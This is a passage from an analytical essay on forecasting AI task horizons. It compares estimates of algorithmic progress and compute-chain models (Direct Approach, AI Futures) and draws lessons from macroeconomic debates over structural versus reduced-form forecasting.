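| 0.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

All nine combinations fit sevenfold horizon growth exactly, so the horizon trend can't show which is right.

A forecaster who picks a slope, and the rate of algorithmic progress that fits the trend with that slope, will get the same trend back by running the chain forward. With a slope of 0.8, fivefold compute growth and 2.28-fold algorithmic progress a year, effective compute grows 11.4-fold and the horizon grows 11.4^0.8 = 7-fold. The chain and the trend line agree by construction, so their agreement is no evidence for either. The choice of slope affects the forecast only when compute or algorithmic progress changes pace. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the rate implied by each slope, the horizon would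 grow 2.7-fold a year with a slope of 0.6 but only 1.4-fold with a slope of 1.0.

To avoid this circularity, a forecaster needs an estimate of s or A that doesn't come from the frontier trend. *10x more training compute* fits horizons to compute across all models and gets a slope of 0.69, but newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes gains that came from methods. Qwen2 72B, for example, used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 and has a much longer horizon. Fitting only the four GPT models with data lowers the slope to 0.51, but their methods differed too. If compute grows fivefold a year, slopes of 0.69 and 0.51 imply algorithmic progress of 3.3-fold and 9.1-fold a year, respectively.

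### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and builds efficiency into Hoffmann's law for loss. In place of the parameters N and training tokens D, the formula uses effective values that grow with the year Y:

N_eff = N × exp(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

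D_eff = D × exp(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Here g_N and g_D are fitted growth rates and Y₀ is a reference year. Effective compute is proportional to the product of the two effective values, so better methods multiply it by exp(g_N + g_D) each year. The central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months.

This approach assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. It also has to separate efficiency from compute in data where both rise together. Whitfill argues that these problems could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower than estimated. With updated data, the estimate's 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

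In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by measuring the effect of compute only among models with the same recipe. They used their capability score and the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Within a family, the recipe stays fixed, so b is constant and the slope of the line gives k. Across generations, b rises as methods improve. The average k for the first three Llama families with enough data (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1) was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives algorithmic progress of

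exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6-fold a year

Their conversion from capability to task horizon, in which the logarithm of the horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit of capability, turns k into the slope s:

s = 3.69 × 0.168 = 0.62

This slope comes from comparing models of different sizes, not from the trend over time, so it adds independent evidence. But it rests on only twelve models. The LLaMA 2 family gives a slope of 0.74 and progress of about fourfold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.44 and about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 gained so little from compute. Including statistical uncertainty, their estimates of yearly progress range from 1-fold to 50-fold. All three families also predate reasoning models, whose scores may respond differently to compute.

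When they instead estimated k from all models at once, it rose to 0.22, and estimated algorithmic progress at the capability frontier fell to 2.7-fold a year. They expected this bias, because fitting all models together counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. The family method removes that bias but uses very little data.

The rise in b is still whatever gain is left over after accounting for the estimated compute of frontier models, so it depends on those estimates. If a developer used twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the method attributes the gain from the extra compute to better algorithms.

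### Retraining old methods

Experiments can separate efficiency from compute more cleanly. Researchers train models with old and new methods at several compute budgets and compare how much compute each method needs for the same result.

Gundlach and colleagues compared modern Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, an earlier type of network. Their models had at most 29 million parameters. At the smallest scales, the improvements they tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so combining gains from individual papers this way can exaggerate progress.

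At larger scales, Transformers gained a much bigger advantage over LSTMs. The reason is a difference in exponents. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−p) with the old method and C^(−q) with the new one. To match a new-method run with compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(q/p), so the efficiency gain is proportional to

C^(q/p − 1)

If q is larger than p, the gain grows whenever developers use more compute, even without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale they use for 2023, and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann advised accounts for a factor of 3.7. Most other improvements hardly changed the exponent.

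The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever larger budgets. The efficiency gain of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twofold relative to an ordinary Transformer, so measured progress is zero in the second case.

This matters for the frontier chain, which treats A as a function of the date alone. If gains depend on scale, A also depends on C, so slower compute growth would also slow the growth of A. Multiplying a slope measured on modern models by a rate of progress measured against LSTMs also counts part of the benefit twice, because the slope already reflects modern models' steeper response to compute.

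Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 assumes the measured exponents hold over five more orders of magnitude of compute. Better settings for LSTMs could also narrow the gap.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment that also varied the training text. They combined model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with recipes ranging from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts are not comparable. At the largest budget, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

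The gains from text and recipe multiply to 44-fold. But when Patel and Han changed both together, they measured 1.57-fold progress a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because separate effects of text and recipe explain 88% of the variation in scores at one budget. The gap between 44 and 15 suggests that the gains overlap more than they describe, or that the estimates are noisy.

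Their figure is also low partly because the experiment includes no reinforcement learning or synthetic text. Its largest run used about 59,000 times less compute than Chinchilla, which could bias the figure in either direction. Some recipe changes mainly help keep large runs stable and do little for small ones, while careful filtering of text may help small models more than large ones.

### Catching up with an older model

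Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reached a much higher estimate in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) by measuring how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier score fell. The paper uses models from 2023 to 2025 and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of twelve levels on the index, Scher selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

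Rates for the nine levels that count towards the weighted average range from 8.6-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and leaving out the highest one lowers the average to about 25-fold. Comparing only a few models can easily produce such extremes. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244-million-fold, over a year.

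A commenter objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without those two models and got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median, so they don't explain why the rate is so much higher than threefold.

Such estimates also depend on the choice of target, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes for computer vision. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. When the target is hard, almost no amount of compute may be enough for those methods, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

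Scher distinguishes catch-up from progress at the frontier, and only frontier progress belongs in a frontier chain. A developer catching up can distil an existing model or copy a method that others have shown to work. Distillation cuts the compute needed to reach a known level, but it can't take a developer past the best existing model in the same way. Catch-up rates are useful for predicting how soon smaller developers will reach today's capabilities, but using them in a frontier chain would probably overstate A. According to MIRI, even Scher's catch-up forecast for the following year was lower than the title suggests, at 20-fold (80% interval 2-fold to 200-fold).

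The table sets the estimates side by side.

| Source | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Compute for the same benchmark average when retraining small models, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Gain over an LSTM, extrapolated to the growing budgets of 2012–2023 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× (1.5 to 64) | Pretraining compute for the same loss, 2012–2023 |
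| Ho and colleagues | 6× (1 to 50) | Compute for the same capability score, with slopes from Llama families |
| Scher | 16× to 60× | Compute for later models to match an earlier score, 2023–2025 |

Similar numbers can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources with halving times of six to eight months. One is Epoch AI's estimate for training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on model prices, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Falling prices are only weak evidence that training compute has fallen, because developers can make a model cheaper to run without reducing the compute needed to train it.

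Epoch AI's review, whose author also worked on two of the estimates in the table, gives a guess of tenfold a year for the rate once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. For a frontier chain, the interval is more useful than the central guess. A forecaster can run the chain at several rates within it, adjusting s each time so that the chain still matches past horizons.

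### Stable scores at a fixed budget

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* that the best score at a fixed compute budget hardly rose over time on most of their benchmarks, though it should keep rising if methods improve several-fold a year.

Zhang and colleagues collected scores for about 7,000 models, mostly open-weight. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores after post-training, as a function of pretraining compute, so about 2% of models should score above the curve. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves give 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 56% on MMLU-PRO. They then fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-PRO and GPQA, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage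 points of 98%. Too many newer models scored above the curve on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

This check has little power to detect progress, because most of the periods are only three months long. Threefold progress a year amounts to a factor of 1.3 in three months. If ten times the compute raises the best attainable score by 15 points, a factor of 1.3 raises it by less than two. The test also barely distinguishes the S-curve from a flat line that ignores compute. The S-curve missed the intended share by 2.2 points on average, and the flat line missed it by 3.6.

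In a second test over a longer period, Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The curves fitted to older models still lay above the best new scores on most benchmarks, with MATH again the main exception. A year of threefold progress would have raised the curve in the example by about seven points, which should have been visible.

This may be partly because algorithmic progress differs between tasks. Pretrained models already score close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-PRO, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below them on MATH, so new kinds of post-training have more room to improve MATH scores. The compute axis also leaves out post-training, so some of the apparent progress in mathematics may come from uncounted reinforcement learning compute. The rise on MATH was concentrated among models with large pretraining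 budgets, as we would expect if the gains depend on scale.

Developers' choices could also hide progress on the other benchmarks. If developers of open models increasingly trained small models on far more text than is optimal, those models would get less from each unit of compute, which would offset the gains from better methods.

Comparing language models by size instead of compute gives a different impression. In another model by Zhang and colleagues, the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter language model rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-PRO and from 3% to 94% on MATH between the earliest and latest dates in the data. But models of the same size can differ in training compute, because training on ten times as much text takes ten times the compute. More compute could therefore explain much of the rise on MMLU-PRO.

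These results are a reason not to use one value of A for every benchmark. A forecaster might assume little progress at fixed compute on a test of knowledge but a lot on a test of mathematics. The results are less useful for forecasting METR's task horizons, because none of the six benchmarks includes long software tasks and the data cover few leading closed models.

### The Direct Approach model

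Some forecasters have built complete chains from investment to a date for very capable AI. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, from 2023, forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. It counts the threshold as reached in the first year t when

A_t × I_t × F_t > T

I_t is the money spent on the largest training run, F_t is the number of operations a dollar buys and A_t is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. T is the effective compute that transformative AI requires with 2023 methods.

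The estimate of T starts from the length of scientific text an AI would have to write before an expert could reliably tell it from human work. The median assumption is about 21,000 tokens. Human judges need more text than an ideal statistical judge, by a factor with a median of 53, so the ideal judge would need about 400 tokens. On average, each token gives that judge evidence equal to the AI's removable loss, which is its loss minus E, the loss of an ideal model. If "reliably" means odds of nine to one, the evidence has to add up to ln 9, or about 2.2, so the removable loss can be at most 2.2/400, or about 0.0055. Under Hoffmann's law, reducing it to that level takes roughly 10^34 FLOP.

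Epoch AI treats this result as a soft upper bound because developers may find a more efficient method than imitating human text. It therefore multiplies the log-scale distance between this result and 10^25 FLOP by five-sevenths, which lowers T to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP in this example.

On the supply side, the model starts from an estimate that algorithmic progress in computer vision is 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, a year. It multiplies this rate by a factor to account for the difference between vision systems and potentially transformative ones, and assumes that progress levels off at a limit. The factor and the limit both come from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. The model also assumes that spending on training runs levels off as it approaches a maximum share of the world economy.

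This chain takes T from the law for loss and a theory of what judges can detect. It therefore doesn't reproduce a capability trend by construction, the way a chain fitted to horizons does, and an error in A changes the date directly. The model's inputs for 2023, $61 million of spending and 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, give 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6.1 orders of magnitude short of the example's T. If physical compute grows 4.1-fold a year, closing that gap takes 6.0 years with algorithmic progress of 2.5-fold a year, 4.4 years with sixfold and 7.5 years with 1.57-fold.

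The full model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch AI presents these as the results of extrapolation, not as its authors' overall view. T is the weakest part of the model. Nobody has tested whether a language model that writes text indistinguishable from an expert's could do the expert's research, and Epoch AI calls the factor for human judges perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

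### The AI Futures Project's timelines model

The AI Futures Project's timelines model treats METR's task horizon as a function of effective compute, which depends on training compute and efficiency. It calibrates that function on past horizons and extends it to the point where AI systems could take over the coding in AI research. Training compute follows a projected path, while efficiency grows with research effort, which depends on compute for experiments and on the work of people and AI systems. As AI does more of the research, efficiency and the horizon grow faster, even if the path of training compute stays the same.

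New horizon data change how much effective compute a doubling seems to need. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months, each doubling takes 3.8 times as much effective compute. If later measurements put the doubling time at four months, each takes only 2.2 times as much. Such a revision moves the forecast date for automated coding earlier, but does not show whether compute or algorithms caused the faster growth.

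A wrong split between compute and algorithms matters once AI speeds up research, because faster research affects A first. Slopes of 1.0 and 0.6 can both fit sevenfold yearly growth in the horizon and fivefold growth in compute, with A growing 1.4-fold a year at the first slope and 5.1-fold at the second. If AI then doubled the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress, a slope of 1.0 would imply that A grows 2.0-fold a year and the horizon 9.8-fold. A slope of 0.6 would imply 26-fold growth in A and 18.6-fold growth in the horizon.

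## What macroeconomists learned about structural models and plain statistical fits

Several compute chains can fit the same past trend and still disagree about what would happen if growth in compute or algorithmic progress sped up or slowed down. Economists have argued about a similar problem since the 1950s. Structural models use equations to describe causes and effects, such as how firms respond to interest rates, so a user can change one cause and calculate the result. Reduced-form models only fit patterns in past data. Structural models have often forecast no better than simple fits, but these fits can be badly wrong about the effect of a new policy.

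### Forecasting contests

By 1970, American economists had built many-equation structural models of the whole economy. *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (Nelson, 1972) compared one of the largest with simple time-series fits, which predict each variable from its own past values and past forecast errors. The simple fits predicted better on data from after the fitting period. Other comparisons from the time, including *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States* (Cooper, 1972), also helped make simple fits popular.

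A structural model might lose such a contest only because its user has to forecast its inputs. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) ruled out this explanation. It tested three structural models that explain exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income and interest rates. Two of them also include expected inflation, and one of those two, the Hooper-Morton model, adds trade balances. Models of this kind had fitted past data reasonably well.

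Meese and Rogoff first fitted the models to monthly data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast exchange rates up to twelve months ahead. They then added a month of data, refitted the models and forecast again, and repeated this until June 1981. They gave the structural models the actual future values of their inputs. Even so, in the main comparison, no structural model had a lower root mean square error at any forecast horizon than a forecast that the exchange rate would not change.

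The table gives the errors at twelve months, in approximate percentages. It comes from a variant that uses price levels instead of money supplies. Meese and Rogoff tried this variant because the demand for money had become hard to model.

| Exchange rate | No change | Frenkel-Bilson | Dornbusch-Frankel | Hooper-Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 13.0 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.3 | 21.8 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
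| Dollar/pound | 10.0 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| Dollar/basket of currencies | 8.7 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The statistical fits generally failed to beat the no-change forecast too, so this result doesn't favor them over theory. One reason may be that a no-change forecast has no coefficients to estimate. Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 0.1 and the data can only estimate it with a standard error of 0.3. Setting the coefficient to zero gives an error of 0.1, which is smaller than the typical error of 0.3 from estimating it.

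A few variants did beat the no-change forecast. For the exchange rate between the yen and the mark, the Dornbusch-Frankel model had an error of 16.0% at twelve months, compared with 19.4% for the no-change forecast. But Meese and Rogoff tried many variants on less than five years of forecasts, so some could have done better by luck alone.

Meese and Rogoff could not establish why the structural models failed. Oil shocks or new policies may have shifted the coefficients, or the equations may have been wrong. In a companion paper, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), they took the coefficients from theory and earlier research instead of estimating them. The models still lost when forecasting less than twelve months ahead, so noisy estimates were probably not the main cause. In a follow-up, *Was It Real?* (1985), they found that the models did somewhat less badly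 on later data.

### When a new policy changes the fitted relation

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) accepted that large economic models forecast well over short periods, but argued that this is no evidence that they can predict the effects of a new policy. People base decisions on what they expect, and a new policy changes their expectations, so it also changes the relations that economists have fitted to their past behaviour.

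One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100, loses 15% of its value in a year, and the firm's cost of capital is 14%. If the firm sells the machine after a year for $85, the year's use costs

100 × 1.14 − 85 = $29.00

A 10% credit lowers the price of a new machine to $90. If the credit is permanent, it also lowers the resale value by 10%, to $76.50, so the cost is

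90 × 1.14 − 76.50 = $26.10

The firm saves $2.90. But if the credit will end within the year, the used machine will sell for $85, and the cost is

90 × 1.14 − 85 = $17.60

The saving is now $11.40, almost four times as much, so firms have a much stronger reason to buy immediately.

Lucas considers a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one. Firms now also have a reason to wait while there is no credit, because machines may soon be cheaper. With a one-in-five chance of a credit next year, the expected resale value falls to $83.30 and a year's use costs $30.70. Introducing the credit then lowers the cost by $13.10, or about 4.5 times the saving from a permanent credit. In Lucas's model, investment responds in proportion to this cost. The standard estimates of the time treated the credit as permanent, so they could have understated its effect several times over.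 (The exact ratio depends on his assumption that firms adjust their equipment within a year.)

His example about inflation shows how a relation that looks stable can disappear when a government tries to use it. Suppose output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected:

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect 2% inflation, a year with 4% inflation has output 1% above normal. An economist who fits output to inflation over this period will find

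output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

In this formula, 4% inflation keeps output 1% above normal only until people expect that rate. The constant then changes from −1 to −2, and output returns to normal. The slope can also change. In Lucas's model, firms respond less to a price rise when general inflation is volatile, because the rise is then less likely to mean that customers want more of their own product.

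Lucas also explained how a model can forecast the next quarter well but be useless for the long run. Forecasters in the 1970s often refitted their equations, ignored data from before 1947 and adjusted an equation's constant when the equation had recently predicted too high or too low. These habits make sense if the coefficients drift. Lucas used a model by Cooley and Prescott in which the coefficients follow a random walk, so random changes accumulate from period to period. Short-term errors can then be small while long-term uncertainty grows without limit.

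The same arithmetic applies to a trend in AI task horizons. Suppose the yearly growth rate, in natural logarithms, changes at random each year by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first year's change affects every later year, the second year's change affects all but one, and so on. After five years, the variance of the forecast error is

0.2² × (5² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 1²) = 2.2

This gives a typical error of 1.48, or a factor of 4.4 in the horizon, compared with a factor of 1.22 after one year. Forecasters could not tell from a good record on one-year forecasts how quickly the error grows.

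### Restrictions that nobody believes

Lucas's critique seems to favour structural models, provided they describe expectations properly. But Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, argued that economists could not credibly estimate the large structural models they used.

To separate causes that move together, an economist has to assume that some variables affect one equation and not another. For example, a frost in Brazil reduces the supply of coffee. If the frost doesn't directly affect American demand, the changes in price and sales that follow show how demand responds to price. But Americans who read about the frost may stockpile coffee before the price rises, in which case the frost also affects demand directly and the assumption fails.

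Large models needed many assumptions like this. One version of the FRB-MIT model treated more than 90 variables as causes from outside the model, while most of its equations included no more than six or eight variables. According to Sims, many variables, such as exports, were treated as outside causes only because explaining them would have taken too much work. Others were treated this way because the government controls them, even though it sets them partly in response to the economy. Sims called claims that these models had separated causes "incredible".

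He still thought the models were useful. A false restriction can improve a forecast by reducing noise, as setting a small coefficient to zero did in the example above. Forecasting the effect of a policy also doesn't always require separating supply from demand. A plain fit can predict the effect of changing a tax that has often changed for reasons unrelated to the market, but an economist needs separate supply and demand curves to predict the effect of a tax that has never existed.

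Sims agreed with Lucas that choosing a new policy rule requires a model of expectations. But he thought most policy work carries out an existing rule, such as keeping prices stable. People already expect the government to follow that rule, so relations fitted to past data can remain accurate when officials use them to compare possible next steps.

As an alternative, Sims proposed vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the past values of all the variables, without assumptions about which causes belong in which equation. These models have many coefficients, so they need a lot of data. Meese and Rogoff's version for the yen used four months of past values for six variables, or 24 coefficients in each equation, and they first fitted it to only 45 months of data. Like the structural models, it did not beat the no-change forecast, so removing doubtful assumptions is not enough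 to make a forecast accurate.

### How much structure a question needs

The economist Jacob Marschak proposed a compromise in 1953. In Weyl's summary (*Slutsky meets Marschak*, 2009), a researcher should begin by finding the smallest set of assumptions and data needed for the prediction of interest. Heckman (2010) adds in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* that many policy questions depend only on combinations of a model's parameters. These combinations are often easier to estimate than the individual parameters.

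A market with a sales tax can illustrate this. Let p be the price buyers pay, t the tax per unit and q the quantity sold:

demand: q = a − b × p

supply: q = c × (p − t)

Solving the two equations for quantity gives

q = ac / (b + c) − t × bc / (b + c)

Raising the tax by one unit therefore lowers sales by bc/(b + c). This equals 1 if b and c are both 2, or if b is 1.5 and c is 3. Someone who has seen sales fall by one unit for each unit of tax can predict the effect of another increase without knowing which pair is right.

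Now suppose the government removes the tax and caps the price below its market level. Sales then equal what sellers are willing to supply, which is c times the cap. Lowering the cap by one unit reduces sales by two units if the first pair is correct and by three if the second is. We can't tell which pair is correct from past taxes and quantities alone, so predicting the effect of the cap requires more data or another assumption.

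Heckman notes that "structural" originally meant a relation that stays the same under a given class of policies. By that definition, a model can be structural for one policy and not for another. The equation for quantity is reliable for a change in the tax, as long as the tax does not change how people decide how much to buy and sell, but not for a price cap. A forecaster should therefore judge a model by whether its relations will hold under the change in question, rather than by how many causes it describes.

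### The record of later structural models

Economists responded to Lucas by building dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead and form expectations about policy. In *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles*, Smets and Wouters (2007) estimated one from seven American data series. They used Bayesian methods, which reduce the noise in the estimates by combining the data with prior beliefs about plausible coefficients. The model's forecasts on new data could compete with those of Bayesian vector autoregressions.

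Matching other methods is a low standard if they all forecast badly. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, found that DSGE models predicted inflation and economic growth very poorly during the Great Moderation, the calm period that began in the mid-1980s. Statistical forecasts and expert judgement did equally poorly.

But the poor forecasts did not show that the model was wrong. If a central bank offsets every change in inflation that it can foresee, only unforeseeable changes remain, and even a perfect model can't predict them. A wrong model may also imply that inflation is unpredictable. Edge and Gürkaynak therefore argued that forecasting accuracy in this period was a poor way to judge models.

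*DSGE Model-Based Forecasting* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2013) examined a harder test, forecasts of the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A version of the Smets-Wouters model that included financial frictions, and used data on the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, compared well with professional economists' forecasts. Del Negro and Schorfheide made this comparison after the crisis, when they knew that finance had been important. It shows that a structural model can help in an unusual period if it includes the right cause, but not that forecasters would have known in advance which cause to include.

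### Would knowing future compute improve a forecast?

A researcher could apply Meese and Rogoff's test to AI forecasting by giving a compute chain the actual compute of later models and checking whether it forecasts their scores better than extrapolating the trend in scores over time.

Pimpale and colleagues came close to this in their backtest, where forecasts from each test model's actual compute were not clearly more accurate than forecasts from its release date. But the backtest was small and did not use measured loss.

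AI capabilities, unlike exchange rates, have a strong trend, so a no-change forecast is hard to beat only over short periods. At METR's doubling time of 130.8 days, the task horizon grows 1.6-fold in three months, less than the twofold error common in measurements of a single model. A no-change forecast could therefore seem accurate after three months. After a year it would be far too low, so a trend line is a fairer benchmark for compute-chain models over longer periods.

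The trend also makes the test harder to interpret. If compute grows at a perfectly steady rate, its logarithm is a straight line in the date:

log(compute) = a + b × date

When compute grows at a steady exponential rate, a straight-line fit on log compute and one on dates give identical forecasts. Giving the first method the true future compute then provides no advantage over the second, however much compute matters. Like the calm period that Edge and Gürkaynak studied, steady growth provides little evidence about which model has the right causes.

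A test is useful only if compute departs from its trend enough to affect measured results. Suppose the horizon is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.62, as Ho and colleagues' estimates imply. If compute is half its expected level, the horizon is lower by a factor of only 1.5, which is less than the usual measurement error for one model. Compute would have to be about a third of its expected level to halve the horizon. Averaging over many models would reveal smaller effects, but only if the models' methods did not change at the same time.

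When compute departs from its trend, a forecaster can run the chain twice, once with the compute forecast in advance and once with the actual figures. If only the second version beats the trend line, the chain's main weakness is its compute forecast. If neither does, the error lies in the links from compute to capability or in the estimate of algorithmic progress, and better data on future chip purchases won't fix it.

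### Where AI forecasting differs from economics

AI developers can run experiments that macroeconomists can't. They can train many models with the same recipe, change only the compute and measure the result, so they don't need a doubtful assumption like the one about coffee to separate the effect of compute from everything else. Marin's loss forecast for its largest Delphi model shows how well a relation fitted to such experiments can extrapolate.

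Sims's objection therefore has little force against the link from compute to loss within one training recipe, but more against models of the frontier, where recipes and compute change together. Even a perfectly controlled experiment on small models may not separate their effects at the frontier, because the gain from a new method can depend on scale.

Lucas's critique also applies to some parts of a compute-chain model more than others. The loss of a model with a given recipe, size and amount of training text does not depend on what anyone expects the government to do. But the recipe and the date of a training run depend on people's decisions. If compute became scarce, developers might work harder on efficiency, or they might make slower progress because they could run fewer experiments. Forecasters can't tell from records of years when compute grew rapidly which effect would be larger. Developers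 who expected a future limit on compute might also start large training runs early, just as firms buy equipment before a tax credit ends.

AI forecasters also have less data than the economists whose models failed. Meese and Rogoff had 100 months of observations and could make about 55 one-month-ahead forecasts for each exchange rate. The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues included only about 20 tests of the date methods. With so little data, a complicated model needs strong outside evidence for its coefficients, and a simple model may forecast better even if it leaves out real causes.

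Economists have candidates for parameters that a policy leaves unchanged, such as how willing people are to delay spending, though they dispute them. AI forecasters have no agreed equivalent above the level of a single recipe. The slope from compute to task horizon is the obvious candidate, but estimates of it differ widely even among Llama families. By Marschak's standard, a forecaster needs this slope to predict the effect of a slowdown in compute, but not to extend a steady trend.

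## Forecasting under a compute cap or slowdown

Growth in compute could slow because of regulation, an international agreement, or the rising cost and building time of data centres. The effect on task horizons depends on how much of past progress came from compute and whether algorithmic progress would slow too. In the most detailed model of this effect, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the horizon. Under other plausible assumptions, the same slowdown delays a one-month horizon by between six months and two years.

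### Why a trend line needs a model

A line fitted to dates has a single slope, which combines growth in compute with growth in efficiency. Suppose each has contributed half of the growth in the logarithm of the horizon. Halving compute growth would then reduce horizon growth by a quarter if efficiency growth stayed the same, or by half if efficiency growth also halved. If developers responded by improving efficiency faster, horizon growth might hardly fall.

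A forecaster who lowers the slope of the trend line to allow for a slowdown has chosen one of these answers. The adjusted line is therefore a small structural model, and it is better to write down its assumptions.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues use two equations. In the first, the task horizon Y depends only on effective compute, the product of efficiency A and training compute C:

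Y = F(A × C)

The second comes from an economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much adding experiments speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. The equation has no term for researchers, human or AI.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value once A^β grows as fast as E^λ. In the long run, therefore,

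growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, and F is a power law with exponent γ (the slope from effective compute to horizon), the result is

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The horizon's growth rate is a constant times g, so halving g halves the growth rate. The power law follows from the other assumptions and the observation that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

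Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI's λ/β. With these values, fourfold yearly growth in compute makes the horizon grow 3.4-fold a year, which matches the original trend of one doubling every 207 days.

### What the test on Llama and Qwen covers

Models in one family share their algorithms, so the first equation predicts that the logarithm of their horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. It also predicts the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with 30 data points from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

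With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because all the Llama models trained on the same text, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter. Replacing actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss raised R² to 0.949, but the trend still levelled off slightly.

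This test covers only the first equation. Comparing models with the same algorithms can't show how running fewer experiments affects algorithmic progress, and that effect accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown.

### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute growth slows after about 2028, which delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because more of the growth needed to reach that horizon happens after the slowdown begins.

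OpenAI's reported planned compute has risen since then, which shortens the delay. In this model's long run, the horizon depends only on the level of compute. If compute doubles every two years after the slowdown begins, doubling the planned compute in each of those years brings every level forward by two years and moves the date from 2033 to 2031.

The faster growth of horizons matters even more. If horizons double every 131 days from Claude Opus 4.6, the one-month horizon arrives in June 2027, before the slowdown in those plans begins, so the slowdown doesn't delay it. The 80% horizon would reach one month about 3.3 doublings later, in August 2028, if the success curve is as steep as it was for Opus 4.5. A slowdown that starts in 2028 would barely delay that.

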